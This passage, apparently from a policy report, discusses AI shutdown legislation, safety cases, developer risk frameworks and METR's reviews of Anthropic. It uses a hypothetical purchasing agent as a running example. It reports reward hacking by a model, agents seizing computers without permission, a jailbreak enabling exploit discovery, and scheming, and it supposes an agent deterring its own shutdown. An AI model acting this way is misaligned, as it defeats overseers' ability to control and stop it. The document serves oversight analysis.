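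The closest Senate counterpart is John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a shutdown mechanism but let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Senate negotiators have also been drafting a broader bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

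Another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses a different premise of the safety case, coverage. According to Giella, it would have NIST, the government's standards institute, develop ways to track agents, verify who built and runs them, monitor them, and grant or revoke their access. A shutdown order doesn't help with coverage, because a company ordered to stop every copy of an agent still has to find them.

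### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has already stopped a leading AI model without using any of these laws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave the same model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of organisations defending computer systems and infrastructure. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

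The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic then trained another filter that blocked the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

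Perez describes the order as an export-control measure. The government never published the order, explained its legal basis, or disclosed any specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

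The episode is good evidence that a developer can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own machines. But lawmakers who want to require companies to cut off particular users need to consider whether the companies can identify those users.

Anthropic restored the models only after it had fixed a stated problem and the government had checked the fix. Perez observes that AI stop laws almost entirely omit rules for restarting. The restart was sensible anyway, but because there was no rule, Anthropic's customers could not know in advance what conditions had to be met before the models came back.

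For a customer, this was an emergency stop it had not requested. If the purchasing agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have lost its model mid-task, while its program, credentials and scheduled jobs stayed in place. The retailer's safe-state premise therefore has to hold when somebody else stops the model. The retailer could test this with a drill in which staff block the connection to A without warning. It would also need people, or another supplier's model, to take over its ordering for several weeks.

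### What the developers' frameworks promise

The leading developers publish frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks. Perez examined the versions current in early October 2026, and none commits the company to being able to interrupt a running model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed in two of the three scenarios it describes for what competitors might be doing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, provides for withholding a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company makes this judgement before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, commits the company to halting further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability until it has specified strong enough safeguards. The framework relies on restricted permissions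 and isolated environments to contain a misaligned model.

OpenAI's actions in August show how limited a halt can be. The company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but it continued development.

Companies also take safety measures that their frameworks don't mention. Anthropic rolled back part of the training of its Mythos Preview model in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and froze some of its training environments in April. It disclosed both decisions only in August. OpenAI's new rule for pausing suspicious activity likewise came from its response to the July incident. Developers can therefore do more than their frameworks describe, but a customer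 cannot rely on a capability that the developer has not promised to keep.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) is a more useful model for a contract, although it does not require a stop either. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand when and how to interrupt it. Developers must also describe how they would roll the system back or turn features off, and how long each step takes to reach every place the system runs. The retailer could ask A for the same figures and for a promise to suspend the retailer's account within a stated number of minutes after a verified request. It could test that promise in its drills, but it could not test a general commitment to manage risk.

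### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters of giving the government power to shut down AI systems argue that companies cannot be left to judge their own systems. A developer loses money when it stops a popular model, usually knows more about the danger than anyone else, and under most existing rules decides whether the threshold for acting has been reached. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue systems. The June order supports his argument, because the government used an older power anyway, and Anthropic got less explanation than a dedicated law would probably have required.

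Government orders can also work, and they account for more of the stops in Perez's incident data than built-in technical means do. But most of those incidents did not involve agents, and where an agent could have had a stop but lacked one, the missing part was usually technical. This favours requiring companies to build and test stops over giving officials the power to order them, although a law could do both.

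An order would also have done little in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whom to order until the company traced the intrusion to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult two other senior officials and decide that an incident had occurred before issuing an order. That might be fast enough for a model that helps criminals over several weeks, but a purchasing agent could spend millions of euros before the officials met.

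Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers compulsory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". OpenAI's agents did take control of computers without permission in July, so he is right only that AI systems can still be shut down. His case for monitoring is stronger, because several of the summer's failures went unnoticed for days or months. But people who detect a failure through monitoring still need a way to stop the system.

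Paul objected to the Kennedy bill because an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software throughout the economy. The House bill's thresholds for computing cost and revenue address much of this objection. But they also exempt smaller companies whose agents could do serious damage, and developers who give their models away.

The most difficult objection to giving officials the power to order shutdowns is that they will sometimes use it wrongly. Suppose they examine 100 alarming reports a year, of which one is a real emergency. If they order a shutdown in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of other cases, they will order on average 0.9 justified shutdowns and about five unjustified ones a year, so around 85% of the orders would be mistakes. The power would still be worthwhile if a justified shutdown prevented more than 5.5 times as much harm as an unjustified one caused.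 This seems likely if the emergency is an attack on hospitals and each mistake suspends one customer's account, but it is much less clear if each mistake withdraws a model from all its users.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses that depend on these models. As more of them build hospitals' schedules or payment systems on a single model, a mistaken shutdown order will do more harm and a justified one will be harder to issue. Both SB 1047 and H.R. 9917 call for considering disruption to critical infrastructure. H.R. 9917 also suggests slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or switching to an earlier version before shutting it off.

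How much to shut down depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that blocking an account or an internet address may be enough when a criminal misuses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

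A mistaken or abusive order also has to be easy to reverse. Under H.R. 9917, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the company could challenge it in a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for restarting. Perez would add both, and would require orders to give written reasons and identify the activity to be stopped. He would also let officials act on imminent harm instead of waiting for a completed incident, and extend their power to cloud companies and other infrastructure operators.

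An attacker could exploit each new power to stop a system by forging an order that makes a developer cut off a competitor's agents, or a hospital's. Developers would have to check an order's origin within minutes, as carefully as the payment service checks a credential, but none of the American bills includes a procedure for this.

### Permission before starting

Every power described so far lets a system run until somebody has a reason to stop it. Some older industries require approval first. In Britain's offshore oil industry, an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. On the railways in the 1990s, the track company had a similar veto over train operators.

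The practical difference is who bears the consequences when the evidence is unclear. The retailer was about 87% confident in its claim that staff could always stop the agent in time. Under H.R. 9917 or the EU's recall powers, that figure would come up only if something went wrong. If a regulator required 95% confidence before launch, the agent would stay off until the retailer had better evidence or made a more modest claim. The retailer would have to run its drills before launch, and someone outside the company would read the results.

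No AI law in Perez's survey requires developers to show that their systems can be stopped. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley supports, comes close. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems, and developers would have to meet safety criteria before releasing them to consumers. LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still lists the September 2025 bill as in committee. The Senate negotiators' draft is weaker because it would let the government block an unsafe model but leave officials to find the danger themselves.

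The offshore rule may work poorly for AI agents. Oil platforms are few and change slowly. The retailer's safety case covers only three months and one version of the model, so it would expire during a four-month review. Companies are also creating agents by the thousand, and a regulator with that many cases to read would probably approve them based on paperwork alone, which is how safety cases have failed before. Westover's worry about commercial pressure also applies, since a refusal would cost a company money on a known date, while an acceptance might never cause visible harm.

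A licence makes more sense for the few companies that develop the most capable models than for everyone who runs an agent. The developer could show a regulator that it can suspend one account, one version or the whole service, and how long each takes. Once the regulator accepted those times, deployers could cite them in their own safety cases, as long as they tested the parts they control.

The railway arrangement suggests a way to cover the deployers without a government licence. The retailer's payment service decides who gets a payment credential. Before issuing one to an agent, it could require the retailer to revoke a trial credential in front of it while payments were under way, and show that no more money moved. The service has reason to require this test because it may have to deal with disputed payments later, and it can carry out the test in an afternoon. But it could not see the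 agent's repeat orders or its jobs on other servers, so each of the other companies the agent depends on would have to set its own condition.

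## How a safety case is reviewed, revised and withdrawn

The companies around the retailer could each test one part of the shutdown, but somebody also has to judge the whole argument. The author is usually the first to do so, and the main objection to safety cases is that authors look for support and overlook defeaters.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct.

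The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, but it missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" while presenting the work as finished. He blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. That record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the air force had added in-flight refuelling only in the 1980s and earlier flights were no guide to its risks.

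A retailer whose purchasing agent has run for six months without serious trouble could make the same assumption. Suppose staff run 300 stop drills and one fails because the duty buyer's phone was off. If the safety case's author excludes that drill as unrepresentative, the 299 successful drills support the claim that the stop fails at most once in 100 attempts. If she counts it, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6%, which is too high to support the claim. An honest author who already believes the stop works might well exclude the failed drill.

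### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that flawed safety cases result from the method itself as well as from careless authors. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to focus on asking how a system could cause harm, because that is how they find dangers.

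Her account of how people reason is hard to dispute, and Nimrod fits it. But the alternatives may not be any better, since somebody always has to decide whether a system is safe enough, and an inspector with a checklist can be biased too.

Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can correct the author's bias. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser on the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. A reviewer therefore needs time, access to the evidence and freedom to refuse approval. At the retailer, this last requirement rules out anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

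Authors can also list the defeaters themselves, although they may include only the ones they can answer. The retailer could check this by asking a reviewer to write a separate list before reading the author's. Suppose the author lists 12 defeaters, the reviewer lists 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The author found half of the reviewer's defeaters, so by the method used earlier for missing credentials, the author's 12 are about half of the total. That makes about 24 defeaters, and the two lists contain only 17 of them. The real total is probably higher than 24, because some defeaters are hard for anyone to think of.

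A more demanding remedy is a counter-case, in which reviewers argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulators read such "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave proposed "risk case" mainly as a better name for a safety case, to keep its writers thinking about danger. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against adding a separate case against the system.

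A counter-case for the purchasing agent might describe a Saturday in December when the agent cannot fill an order and opens an account with a new marketplace. The duty buyer has had three false alarms that week, so when a fourth alert arrives, she pauses the agent and does nothing more. The marketplace keeps charging the company card until Monday. The safety case's author would have to show which of these steps could not happen, which is harder than stating in general that coverage is good.

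### What AI developers have left out

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed the safety case without much of the work that should come before it. They identify several gaps, including the neglect of design decisions.

Developers concentrate on catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues define these as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, but a system that pursues the wrong goal can do harm well below that level. Feakins and colleagues ask when such a fault becomes a hazard and who decides. In older industries, engineers keep a hazard log, which tracks what people are doing about each hazard. They first try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, and a named risk owner either accepts the remaining risk or funds more work.

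OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, presented a training method that cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues regard this as an implicit argument about risk reduction. In a full safety case, someone would have to take responsibility for the scheming that remains.

Some researchers think a developer's organisation matters more as AI systems become more capable and harder to inspect. They disagree with those who treat organisation and training culture as relevant only to less capable systems. The Nimrod review supports their view, because much of its criticism concerned how people worked. There are also no industry standards yet that set detailed safety requirements for AI developers, so each developer has to choose its own.

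Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, which he thinks are bad for people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers him only if developers use safety cases that way. Their example covers only two hazards, and they have not shown that their approach would catch dangers that other AI safety cases miss.

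### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest safety arguments that an AI developer has published. One part claims that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low. In its previous report, Anthropic had called this risk very low. Eight supporting claims include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use to cause harm without anyone noticing.
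- Severe misalignment that Anthropic does not know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
- Catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic does know about is likely to be mitigated.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

Anthropic also lists defeaters (ways its argument could be wrong), such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. It includes a review by its own model, Claude. The review may catch errors in the reasoning, but a hidden fault in Claude could also affect the review.

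Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

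Under the four-type classification of safety arguments, METR accepted an inability argument and doubted the control and trustworthiness arguments. METR's agreement therefore applies only to the models of July 2026, and a more capable successor would need better evidence of control or trustworthiness than METR found.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because its agreement did not rest mainly on the monitoring. But the public version would have misled a customer who was counting on that monitoring as a backup.

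In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had supported this claim partly with a staff survey, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

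Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, is less forgiving. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he discusses an incident Anthropic disclosed, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Such an incident is a defeater that has already occurred, so a safety case's author should say which claim it weakens and by how much.

Reviews can still uncover problems before the reviewers reach a verdict. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early attempt at this kind of review. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. In August 2026, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR when it found a set that its search for unauthorised access had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent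 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, in addition to the three it had already disclosed. The retailer might get some of the same benefit just by assembling its logs for an outsider.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mostly from information that Anthropic supplied. By November, it had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on much wider access to the company.

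| Review | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Edit it, subject to METR's approval of the final version |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it (it did neither) |
| November, automated research | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |

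On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

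In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Wider access has not given the public much more to check. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold,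 a judgement close enough for the missing evidence to matter.

Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against such secrecy weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She says companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

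Cotra's complaint applies less to a claim about stopping an agent. A claim such as "within two minutes of the call" is precise enough for an outsider to test, and Developer A could publish how long it takes to suspend an account without revealing anything useful about how it trains models. But METR's October and November reviews dealt with misalignment and automated research, so neither is evidence that Anthropic can suspend a customer's agent quickly. The retailer would need to ask for that evidence separately.

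### What outsiders can check for most agents

Most agents get no such scrutiny. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, the academic survey of 30 agents that Perez cited, found no published results from internal safety tests for most of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A few products acted autonomously and had no documented way for a user to stop them.

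The index records only what companies have made public, so an agent with no testing entry may have passed many private tests, and some companies have probably published more since 2025. But the retailer cannot cite a test in its safety case if it doesn't know the test exists. Audits required by law will not fill this gap soon, because the Illinois law covers only large developers. The retailer's best chance of getting test results is to ask before it signs a contract, while the seller still wants its business.

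### Keeping the case current

Even a well-reviewed safety case goes out of date. Safety engineers call a safety case that sits unread after approval "shelf-ware". To avoid this, the retailer can turn the assumptions behind its premises into measurements, each with a limit and a person who checks it. For example, it could count the credentials in use that are not on its list, with a limit of zero. It could also measure how long staff take to call for a stop after somebody plants a fault, with a limit of three minutes.

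Some changes should reopen the case whatever the measurements show. The retailer might agree on these rules before launch:

| Event | Premises to re-examine first | Until the review is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A changes the model | Noticing, non-interference | The agent runs without helpers and with a lower spending limit |
| Staff want to connect a new tool or supplier | Coverage, effect | The connection stays off |
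| Staff want to give the agent a new permission | All seven | The permission stays off |
| A live drill fails | The premise that failed, and any results from the test copy that contradict the drill | The agent stays off |
| An incident occurs at the retailer, or elsewhere with the same model | Any premise that the incident contradicts | The agent stays paused until staff have checked for the same fault |

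Reviewing only the premises that an event affects keeps the work manageable. Suppose that in three months developer A changes the model twice and staff connect a new supplier three times. Running all 1,796 trials on the test copy takes 12.5 days, so repeating them after each of these five changes would take more than 62 of the 91 days. After connecting a new supplier, staff can instead keep the results for the payment service's credential check and test only the routes by which that supplier could take money.

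Staff may match a change to the wrong premise. For example, a new supplier might send messages that confuse the model, which affects non-interference, but staff would not check that premise first. They should therefore repeat a few tests of every premise after any change, and all the tests when the case expires. If nobody renews the case after three months, the agent should lose its credentials automatically, just as its ordering credential lapses after 60 seconds.

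When a review finds problems, the retailer can often revise the claim. If drills fail only at night, it could limit the claim to office hours and run the agent only then. It should withdraw the case when the remaining evidence no longer supports any useful claim. Changing the document alone would not stop the agent, so withdrawal means revoking the agent's credentials that day and telling the companies that relied on the case, such as the payment service.

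The retailer has to choose this fallback in advance, because the pressure to keep going will be greatest when the fallback is needed. Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an October dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

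A company that wrote its rule before it understood the technology may have good reason to change that rule. But outsiders cannot rely on a promise to stop if the company can rewrite it once stopping becomes expensive. The retailer could let anyone propose a looser fallback, but require the reviewer's agreement and delay the change until the next safety case. It could adopt a stricter fallback immediately.

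If the fallback is too hard to live with, managers will find reasons to extend an expired safety case. Staff should therefore practice the fallback by doing the purchasing themselves for a day every few months, which also shows how many people it would require.

### When the agent can sign contracts

Suppose that after three good months, the retailer wants the purchasing agent to sign supply contracts, because buying at fixed prices is cheaper than ordering day by day. A typical contract would commit the retailer to 20,000 euros a month for a year, or 240,000 euros in total. That is four times what the agent can spend on ordinary orders in five minutes at peak, so a stop that meets its limit could still come too late to prevent a contract of that size.

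The stop would otherwise work as before, but a contract signed a minute earlier stays in force after all the agent's credentials are revoked. The agent may also have sent offers that suppliers can accept the next morning. A list of unfinished orders and payments would no longer be enough to describe a safe state. Staff would also need a list of open offers and a way to withdraw them.

Non-interference also gets harder to support. The agent could sign a contract with a heavy penalty for missed orders, which would make staff reluctant to stop it, or rent a server in the retailer's name. It could do either without breaking into anything, and it might sign the contract just because the supplier offered a better price in return.

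The retailer could respond with four controls:

- A signing service outside the agent program holds each contract for 24 hours before sending it, and a call to stop cancels everything it is holding.
- The service refuses any contract worth more than 10,000 euros or lasting more than three months.
- Every contract lets the retailer cancel within 14 days without a penalty.
- The retailer tells its suppliers in writing that no contract binds it without a number from the signing service.

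The written notice deals with a legal defeater. In many countries, a supplier can hold a company to a deal if the supplier reasonably believed that whoever made the deal had the authority. Revoking the agent's credential does not change that belief.

These controls would rule out the contract that prompted the request, because it is worth 240,000 euros. The agent could instead draft contracts of that size for a buyer to sign, which would keep most of the saving in price and reopen much less of the safety case. The agent may therefore not need the permission.

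Reviewing the request would also expose a weakness in the existing case. In many countries, an email accepting a supplier's terms can form a contract without a signature. The purchasing agent has been able to send email since it started, so it may already have the power the retailer is now thinking of granting. The reviewer should reopen the coverage premise at once, and staff should search three months of sent email for anything a supplier could treat as an acceptance.

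If the retailer grants the permission and later finds a contract that bypassed the signing service, it should revoke the signing credential the same day. It cannot then simply return to the old safety case, because the contracts already signed will still commit it to purchases. Someone has to take responsibility for a list of these contracts, with the last date each can be cancelled.
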